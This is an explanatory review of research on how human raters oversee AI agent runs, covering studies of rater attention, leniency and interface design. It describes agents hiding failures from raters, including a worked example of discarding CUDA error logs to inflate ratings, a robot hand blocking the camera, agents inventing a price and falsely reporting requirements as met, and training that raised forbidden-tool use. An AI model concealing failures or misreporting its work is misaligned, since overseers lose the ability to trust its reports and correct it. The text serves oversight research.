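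The robot didn't need any concept of an evaluator to do what OpenAI describes as tricking the evaluators. Training reinforced whatever movements earned good ratings, and putting the hand in the right part of the picture was enough to earn them.

Training an agent on raters' verdicts can make misleading recordings more common. An untrained robot might occasionally block the camera's view by accident, but if this earns it a reward, it will keep doing it. Raters who were accurate on earlier runs may become much less accurate as training continues.

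### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the rater sees only a recording. The rater assigns a probability to each run that could have produced the recording, then averages the values of those runs, weighted by probability. This average is the *apparent value* of the recorded run. The run's *true value* is the value the rater would assign with full knowledge.

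*Overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, and is zero if it doesn't. *Underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Together they give a simple equation:

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

Training on ratings favors the behavior with the highest apparent value. If that behavior looks better than the truly best behavior but is actually worse, then by the equation raters must, on average, overestimate it more than the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both.

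In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than it would if it behaved in the best way, and the rater overestimates it more. In the second, which they call *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent achieves less. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead uses all of it to prove how much work got done.

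### A hidden error message, in numbers

Lang and colleagues illustrate both problems with an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to its command.

Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The installation succeeds half the time.

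If CUDA fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. An agent that stopped after installing the drivers would leave the same log. The run with the hidden error has a true value of −5, and the run that stopped early has a true value of 1, so a rater who considers them equally likely gives the log −2. A rater who can see the failure gives −4. Hiding the error improves the rating by two points, even though it makes the true result one point worse.

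The table gives the average value of each choice after the drivers are in place, for a rater who sees no mention of CUDA and thinks there is a 50% or 90% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| The agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

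If a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure, hiding errors gets the best ratings, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points. This is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging gets better ratings only if the rater puts that chance above five-sixths.

Suspicion can also cause a problem called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Stopping is now the best choice, with a true value of 1, while an honest attempt averages −2.5. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure rates it −4.4. An agent trained on these ratings will attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks the same to the rater as hiding a failure.

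In this example, no level of rater suspicion leads to the right behavior when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three. Stopping always produces the suspicious log. Trying CUDA and hiding any error produces the same log when it fails, but it occasionally produces a visible success, so its average rating is always higher than the rating for stopping.

### What the theory assumes about the rater

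The results depend heavily on what the rater believes about unseen events. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can discard error messages in effect has 0% suspicion and gives the silent log the full point. In the model, these beliefs also stay fixed while the agent's behavior changes. If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the ratings would be correct on average and the incentive to mislead would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, and even that rater could be wrong about individual runs.

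The model also assumes that raters tend to choose the run with the higher apparent value, with some randomness, and that the training system has unlimited comparisons to learn from. Its main result further assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. In the model, the recording depends only on the state of the environment. This excludes agents that describe their own work, which have an additional way to mislead raters.

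The theory describes what training rewards, not how often real agents mislead people, and Lang and colleagues tested it only with simulated raters. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback seemed to make language models better at misleading people. But ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* attributes much of that result to major bugs. It reports no evidence for the original claim in one of the experiments after correcting it, but accepts that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training language models only for success on a search task raised their use of a forbidden tool to nearly 100%, but they used an automatic score instead of human raters.

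A training system could interpret raters' verdicts differently if it had information about what the raters believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, a system with that information can treat a good rating as approval of grasping the ball, not of placing the hand in front of it.

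Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. Standard training found the best behavior in none of them, while training with a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of which they attribute to luck. The method failed in the CUDA example where installation had a 50% chance of success. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors, so the ratings can't show which behavior the rater would prefer.

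In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate them, but their work is theoretical. Even a perfect model of those beliefs would only help the training system interpret the ratings. A developer still couldn't tell from it whether a particular run had succeeded.

### Evidence that would expose hidden failures

For failures like these, more careful viewing doesn't help, but a different kind of evidence can.

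| Hidden failure | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent discards an installation error | Checking whether the software is installed and runs |
| The robot's hand is in front of the object | A second camera or depth cues |
| A permission change affects too many files | Comparing file permissions before and after the run |
| A summary reports tests that never ran | The action log, or running the tests |
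| A better option was on a page the agent never opened | An independent search |

Inspecting the final state is often the most direct check. In another case from *VeriCUA*, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Both automated judges used for comparison accepted the run, but the app's stored files included all three clips. This inspection usually has to happen before the environment shuts down. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can reuse the agent's browser session, and it records its own actions separately so that nobody confuses them with the agent's.

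*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) proposes inspecting the state only after steps that can change stored data, such as submitting a form or sending a message. If five steps in a run of 100 can do this, checking those five catches the same wrong changes as checking all 100, with about a twentieth as many false alarms. This approach could still miss harm that changes no stored data, such as reading a private file.

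The final state is also weak evidence of why an agent acted. *SCOUT*, which inspects the machine after a run, was weaker at detecting sabotage, partly because it relied on visible results and gave too little weight to the agent's intent. Tests also cover only the problems that someone thought to test for.

Training can at least teach raters to recognize when a recording doesn't show enough to judge the run. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data. With a similar option for whole runs, researchers could see where they need more evidence. The option would work only when the rater suspects that something is missing, and the screenshots of the permission change might not raise that suspicion.

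## Attention over long recordings

Even when a recording contains evidence of a failure, the rater has to notice it. The evidence may be one line in a log of 150,000 characters, or a few seconds in the middle of a video. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events, and two of their findings suggest that raters of long runs will miss some of this evidence. People detect fewer targets the longer they watch, and they miss rare targets more often than common ones. Both findings come from tasks quite unlike reviewing an agent's run, and apply only in part.

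### Watching for a long time

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as people keep monitoring for rare events. Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943 because British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In Mackworth's test, people watched a blank clock face for two hours while its single hand moved in small, equal jumps. They had to respond whenever the hand jumped twice as far as usual. Performance declined after half an hour, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

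Detection can fall because people notice fewer signals or because they become more reluctant to report one when unsure. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone can't separate these two causes. The same would be true for a rater who catches fewer failures late in a session. If false rejections also fall, the rater may simply have become more lenient.

A double jump on Mackworth's clock lasts only a moment, whereas a rater can usually pause, rewind or reread a recording. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, and medical screening, where the image stays until the reader moves on. Many laboratory vigilance tasks are also boring and demand little thought, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far their results extend to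 places such as offices. Reading a log at one's own pace is closer to medical screening, while letting a video of an agent crossing a Minecraft landscape play at normal speed is closer to watching Mackworth's clock.

### Looking for something rare

The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a target more often when it rarely appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

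In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked whether people fail to see rare targets or see them but answer too fast. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
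|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People made corrections after the display had disappeared, so they must have noticed the tool and pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the error rate when people can correct themselves. That is a strong conclusion from ten people per group, especially since people still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones after corrections.

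Participants also took less than three seconds per display on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that hasty answers explain missed tumors, and cited a study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, cites later evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Having more time and the chance to go back probably helps raters correct slips, but it can't help them with something that never caught their attention.

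A recent experiment used participants who resemble crowdworkers more closely. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people hired through the online platform Prolific. They searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

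The low-prevalence group missed more targets, and people in both groups were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, prevalence explained little once the researchers took mind wandering into account. They concluded that mind wandering accounts for much of the effect of prevalence, but probably not all. The evidence is correlational because people reported their own mind wandering and researchers can't assign it at random. The frequent questions may also have pulled people's attention back to the task, so their minds might wander more in ordinary work.

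Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have not worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, but it also raised false alarms. The equivalent for agent runs would be to mix in batches of runs with known failures, which would probably also lead raters to reject more successful runs.

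### What is rare in an agent's run

Whether the low-prevalence effect applies to agent runs depends on what the rater is looking for. Nearly half of the phone runs in the study by Wang and colleagues failed, so a rater judging their outcomes would see failures often. With a very weak agent, successes are rare and the effect should produce false rejections. Raters disagreed about the few successes of DeepMind's playroom agent without vision, which is consistent with this prediction, though those successes may just have been hard to judge. As agents improve, failures will become rare, and the effect should then produce false acceptances.

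In error localization, the target is rare even when failures are common. In the failed runs of *LongRCA Bench*, only about 0.6% of steps are root causes. The comparison with visual search is loose, because an error in a run tends to leave traces. The misread price in the Fort Lauderdale trip, for example, came up again in later steps, so a rater who missed it the first time had more chances to notice it.

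Raters may also miss rare kinds of failure even if they catch common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, but the result suggests that a rater who regularly catches wrong dates and unfinished forms could overlook the one run in a thousand where the agent exposes login credentials.

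### Supervising a coding agent

The most relevant experiment with an AI agent is reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and all knew some Python, most at an intermediate level. They supervised the agent live and could read and edit its code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

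The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the last two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

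Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), not counting one attempt that produced no usable result. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved defects than for unresolved ones, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. A developer who sent only low-confidence verdicts for a second review would miss most failures of this kind.

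In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check of the code, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. But these actions often could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

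Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. They recognized what it meant in 30 of those and fixed the code in 26, and they resolved two more defects in other ways. Of the 43 unresolved cases, participants never produced revealing evidence in 34, misread it in five, and spotted the problem but did not fix it in four. So the main difficulty was working out what to examine. Staying alert would not have been enough, although a more engaged participant might have thought of better tests.

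Attention may still have played a part. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A visible failure seems to have made participants suspicious only until the next correct task. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in that people search less thoroughly after finding nothing wrong.

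However, the samples are tiny. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 40% of the 35 later cases is 14, but the two groups add up to 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

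These results can't give an error rate for crowdworkers who watch recordings. The participants knew some Python, and those with more experience in it did better. They could also test the code, which a person with only a video or log can't do. On the other hand, they were trying to finish work, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Someone whose only job is to find faults might look harder.

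### Does more time lead to detection?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must be a result of detection, because anyone who found a defect then had to repair it and check the repair. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that people would catch more defects if they took longer.

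Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect and 43% when they did not. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 minutes of other activity when they resolved the defect, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 minutes when they did not. Participants therefore spent most of the additional five minutes not typing. They may have been reading and thinking carefully, but they may also have been waiting for an agent to make a repair.

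Comparing the six tasks gives no support to the idea that time alone is what counts.

| Task | Silent defects resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |
| Build class attendance lists | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Report the status of gym equipment | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Order a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
| Merge duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
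| Total charges and refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |

Participants spent longer on the class-time task than on the billing task but resolved far fewer defects in it. The defect in the class-time code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and someone who never thought of that case could study the results for a long time without finding anything wrong.

The search experiments support the same conclusion. Fleck and Mitroff found that people tend to answer faster before they miss a rare target, but forcing them to slow down did not eliminate these misses. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people took slightly longer to report correctly that no target was there when their minds wandered. A long viewing time can therefore reflect either close study or a wandering mind.

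A very short review is good evidence that a rater could not have examined a long run, though spending longer is only weak evidence that they did. To measure how much extra time helps, researchers would need to randomly assign different time limits, or at least record when each person first noticed the defect and exclude time spent on repairs.

### How long careful review takes

Reported review times range from a few minutes to a couple of hours. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) employed three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, to check errors that an AI judge had flagged. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) used reviewers from academic and industrial research to audit agents that handle industrial equipment data. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared answers about very long videos. They are among the few crowdworkers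 with reported times for long recordings, though they did not judge agent runs.

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced data scientists (Pisupati and colleagues) | Flagged errors in a customer-service run | About 20 minutes |
| The same data scientists | Flagged errors in a data-analysis run | About 30 minutes |
| Academic and industrial reviewers (Badave and colleagues) | An industrial run, as a PDF | 8 to 12 minutes |
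| Computer science students (Zhang and colleagues) | A failed run, to find its root cause | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Crowdworkers (*PlaylistEval*) | Two answers about long videos, with selected moments | Medians of 7 to 11 minutes |

The times were shorter partly because the raters had less to do. The crowdworkers saw moments that an AI model had picked out, so they did not have to watch everything. Even the data scientists did not have to search for errors that the AI judge had missed. Full annotation can take much longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for one run on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs that are each expected to take an experienced engineer about one hour.

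If each run takes 20 to 30 minutes to review, a rater will reach the point where the performance of Mackworth's observers began to decline within one or two runs. The rater's accuracy may not fall then, because reviewing a log is more varied than Mackworth's task and the rater sets the pace. Dissanayake and colleagues found that physiological arousal declined over their sessions, but participants resolved more silent defects in the second half, after seeing their earlier results. Feedback and practice may have outweighed any fatigue. A test of session length would need to give raters runs in random order, without feedback, and compare their accuracy early and late in the session.

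### What playback checks can prove

Researchers can't see whether a remote rater is paying attention, so some check whether the video played. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Video2World, a benchmark in which agents recreate a filmed action as a robot simulation. Raters compared two simulations with the original video and could not submit a preference until at least 90% of each playable video had run at normal speed.

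This rule prevents a rater from voting after a glance at the first frame. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it checks that the video played, not that the rater kept paying attention. A video can play while the rater reads something else. The rule also lets raters skip a tenth of each video, which in a ten-minute recording is a minute, long enough to contain a decisive mistake.

Verdicts also varied when raters played the recordings in full. Each of the 12 raters, who were authors of the paper or company employees, judged one comparison twice, and only eight gave the same answer both times. The three raters judging each comparison all agreed on the direction of preference in 31 of 81 comparisons. These differences may reflect inattention, or some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, and the playback record can't show which.

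Other studies use simpler locks. *WorldJen* (2026), which compares AI-generated videos, locks the voting buttons for ten seconds so that each short clip plays through at least once. *What Would You Click?* (2026), a study of video thumbnails, disables skipping to encourage genuine viewing. For long agent runs, disabling skipping could do harm because it forces raters to sit through loading screens when they could be rechecking a suspicious step. If it also blocks rewinding, it removes the main advantage a recording has over Mackworth's clock.

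These studies used their rules to protect data quality and did not test whether the rules made verdicts more accurate. They also do not show whether raters judge a run as well at double speed or after skipping the uneventful parts. The effect probably depends on the run. Double speed may barely affect accuracy during a long walk in Minecraft but reduce it a lot when an error message appears for two seconds.

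Checking raters' verdicts gives more information than checking whether they played the recording. *SENSEI* (2020), a study of video streaming quality, did both. The researchers rejected crowdworkers who did not play every video in full or who rated any video above a reference copy with the best possible quality. The second rule can catch someone who played every video but rated at random, though it may also reject an honest worker who saw no difference between two copies.

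Researchers could include a few recordings of agent runs with known failures. The choice of failure matters because a rater who catches an obvious crash may still overlook a subtle error. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily noticed code that failed its checks but missed most of the silent defects.

Researchers can also ask raters for evidence. *PlaylistEval* required workers to explain each choice in at least 20 words, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that someone watched closely. A step or timestamp that supports the verdict would be harder to fake, and another person could check it in seconds. This works better for rejections than for acceptances, because a rater who accepts a run can cite the successful result but can't cite a single moment to show that the agent made no mistakes.

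## Systematic errors in judging agent runs

A distracted rater may pass a bad run or fail a good one. Such *random errors* tend to cancel out when several people judge the same runs. *Bias* is error in the same direction for most raters, so averaging their judgments doesn't remove it.

Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeeded. Raters who misjudge one run in ten at random will wrongly pass about five and wrongly fail about five, so they will still report a success rate of about 50%. Raters who pass every good run and 30% of the bad ones will report 65%, and averaging the reports of a hundred such raters still gives 65%. A majority vote also doesn't correct the verdict on runs that most raters misjudge.

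### Sensitivity and criterion

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a rater tends to call bad runs good or good runs bad. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates accuracy into the effects of *sensitivity*, which is how well a rater can tell good runs from bad ones, and the *criterion*, which is how good a run has to look before the rater calls it good.

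Signal detection theory assumes that each run gives the rater an impression that can be placed on a scale from bad to good. Good runs make a better impression on average, but some bad runs look better than some good ones. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the rater's cutoff for accepting a run, relative to the midpoint between the averages. Here, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means that the rater accepts runs readily.

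Both numbers come from two rates. If H is the share of good runs that the rater accepts and F is the share of bad runs that the rater accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Take three raters who all have a sensitivity of 2 and who judge equal numbers of good and bad runs.

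| Rater | Criterion | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Strict | +1 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The lenient and strict raters have the same accuracy, but a reward model trained on the lenient rater's verdicts would learn from many more failures labeled as successes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the similar point that when people work with AI recommendations, their cutoff can move while their overall performance looks unchanged.

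Measuring both false acceptances and false rejections requires a mix of good and bad runs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch gives full marks to someone who rejects everything. Rosset and colleagues checked 30 runs that annotators had passed and found eight failures. Because this check covered only passed runs, it could reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. Their work also offers other evidence of leniency. When a separate group of annotators changed their verdicts after seeing an AI verifier's reasoning, nearly all the changes were from success to failure.

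### Three studies of people checking a web agent

The most detailed evidence on how people check an agent's finished work comes from three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran with the web agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about AI agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the opening, exploratory study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they wanted. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together failed at one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

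In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. So some of the false acceptances came from people who had noticed a problem.

The next study tested three ways of summarizing a completed run. A *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *Citation* summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A *Specification* listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, marked which requirements the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made. Participants could always open the full log too. With each design, they judged two wrong outputs and one right one.

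| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | Correct verdicts on right outputs | Average time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

With every design, participants judged correct outputs much more accurately than incorrect ones. The ranking of the designs is less certain, because each design had its own three tasks and some errors may have been easier to spot. Participants also spent the most time with the Specification and returned to the full log more often when using it (eight times, against four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation summary), so its advantage may come from closer checking that the design happened to prompt.

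The last study was a better-controlled comparison of two interfaces. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, half of them wrong. They used a recreation of Magentic-UI's original interface for four outputs and a new, richer one for the other four. The richer interface linked a list of requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the log and the screenshots. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces. Participants could browse the web freely, had a soft limit of five minutes per output, and had to answer yes or no.

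Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (73%) with the original interface and 37 (77%) with the richer one. The published averages imply that they rejected two correct outputs with the original interface and none with the richer one, and accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each. The richer interface helped participants find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but didn't help them find more errors.

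On a scale from 1 to 7, raters' average confidence in the wrong outputs they accepted rose from 3.6 with the original interface to 4.8 with the richer one, while their confidence in the right outputs they accepted fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7. Low confidence was therefore some indication of a mistaken acceptance with the original interface, but not with the richer one. The increase for wrong outputs is based on 11 verdicts in each condition, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have been partly responsible. The researchers had prepared the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface displayed a check mark next to a requirement even if the agent had falsely reported meeting it.

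Confidence was a poor guide in the Python experiment too. It stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects people found varied widely.

### How lenient were they?

The verdicts in the last two studies allow a rough estimate of sensitivity and criterion. With the Flowchart, participants accepted 11 of 12 right outputs and misjudged 14 of 23 wrong ones. The formulas apply directly if each of those 14 verdicts counts as an acceptance. With the Specification, participants accepted all 12 right outputs, so the formulas need a correction because z(100%) is infinite. A standard one, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, so 12 of 12 becomes 12.5 of 13, or 96%.

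| Display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 11 of 12 | 14 of 23 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Specification | 12 of 12 | 8 of 23 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Original interface, last study | 22 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Richer interface, last study | 24 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 2.2 | −1.0 |

If the figures are taken at face value, people were about equally ready to accept an output with the Flowchart and the Specification, but could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones much better with the Specification. The criterion is negative in all four rows, which indicates that people were lenient in accepting outputs.

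The exact values are unreliable. If one more person had rejected the single correct output in the Specification condition, the estimated sensitivity would have dropped from 2.1 to 1.6 and the criterion would have moved from −0.7 to −0.4. The apparent gain from the richer interface depends on two verdicts, both about correct outputs. The calculation also treats 12 people as if they were one rater with one cutoff.

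In the study of summary designs, participants could also answer "insufficient information to confirm". Before the analysis, but after seeing how the study ran, the researchers decided to count this answer as correct for some tasks. These were one of the two wrong outputs in each of the Flowchart and Specification conditions, both wrong outputs in the Citation condition, and the one right output in the Flowchart condition. Some people who "caught" an error may therefore only have said that they couldn't tell, and the 11 acceptances of the Flowchart's right output may include some people who didn't accept it. Where the answer counted as incorrect, the estimate wrongly treats it as an acceptance. The last study had no such option, so its rows are easier to interpret.

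Raters who are offered an "I don't know" option may not use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy only partly restored them. The participants were answering questions rather than checking an agent's work, but raters who see an agent's confidently worded final answer may be similarly reluctant to say they don't know.

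All of this evidence comes from people who work in technology. Crowdworkers could be even more lenient. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people hired through Prolific on tutoring decisions. The Prolific group followed wrong AI suggestions more often under most ways of presenting the suggestions. When the AI both highlighted text and explained its reasoning, the Prolific group followed wrong suggestions 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the tutors. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI only explained its reasoning.

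### When leniency is a mistake

A lenient criterion isn't always an error. If nearly every run succeeds, a rater with a doubtful impression should usually accept. The best cutoff depends on how common bad runs are and on what each mistake costs:

best c = ln[(bad runs / good runs) × (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection)] / d′

Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 2 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If nine runs in ten are good, the best criterion is about −1.1, which is even more lenient than the participants were. If two outputs in three are wrong, as in the study of summary designs, the best criterion is about +0.35, and −0.7 is much too low. People who expected the agent to be right most of the time may have applied a leniency that suits reliable agents to a setting where most outputs were wrong. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a related conclusion with its own model,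 in which being ready to accept AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

The harm done by each kind of error can matter as much as how often runs are good. If nine runs in ten are good but a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the two factors cancel and the best criterion is zero, which favors neither verdict. A rater who formed habits on low-stakes work is likely to be too lenient when their verdicts will train a reward model or when they are checking whether an agent exposed someone's data.

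Changing raters' criterion is easier than improving their sensitivity, but telling them to be suspicious would reduce false acceptances only by increasing false rejections. With a sensitivity of 0.9, roughly what people achieved with the Flowchart, a neutral rater would still accept about a third of the bad runs and reject about a third of the good ones.

### A reasonable process as a reason for trust

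Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain each verdict. When participants had accepted a wrong output, the most common theme in their explanations was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct. Another reasoned that they could have followed a similar process.

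Judging an answer by the agent's process is partly reasonable, because a sensible procedure makes a correct answer more likely. Participants also used the process to find errors. When the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, one participant noticed that no step checked whether a reviewer had a child. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as opening the right page and misreading the number on it. A summary that labels this step "find price" shows that the agent opened the page but not that it misread the number. Participants caught the fewest errors with the Flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process.

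The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer without opening all of the screenshots, because the display offered support for every criterion they could think of. In the last study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports what seems to be a similar shortcut among software developers, some of whom treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

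It is unclear whether hiding the process would help. Participants complained that the Specification took the result out of context, and several struggled to follow it. Participants' explanations of their verdicts are self-reports given afterwards, so someone who accepted an answer for no particular reason might still write that the process looked logical.

A randomized experiment avoids that problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, hired high school graduates through Prolific to judge AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five display formats. The study didn't test agent runs, but most of its raters couldn't solve the problems themselves.

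| What the rater saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for reasoning traces. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. By the formulas above, their sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, and their criterion became more lenient, from about −0.2 to −0.4. The reasoning seems to have given them some useful information and also made them more willing to accept answers. When people saw arguments on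 both sides, sensitivity rose by about as much and the criterion hardly changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 54% to 47%, but each percentage is based on roughly 100 verdicts, so the drop could easily be chance.

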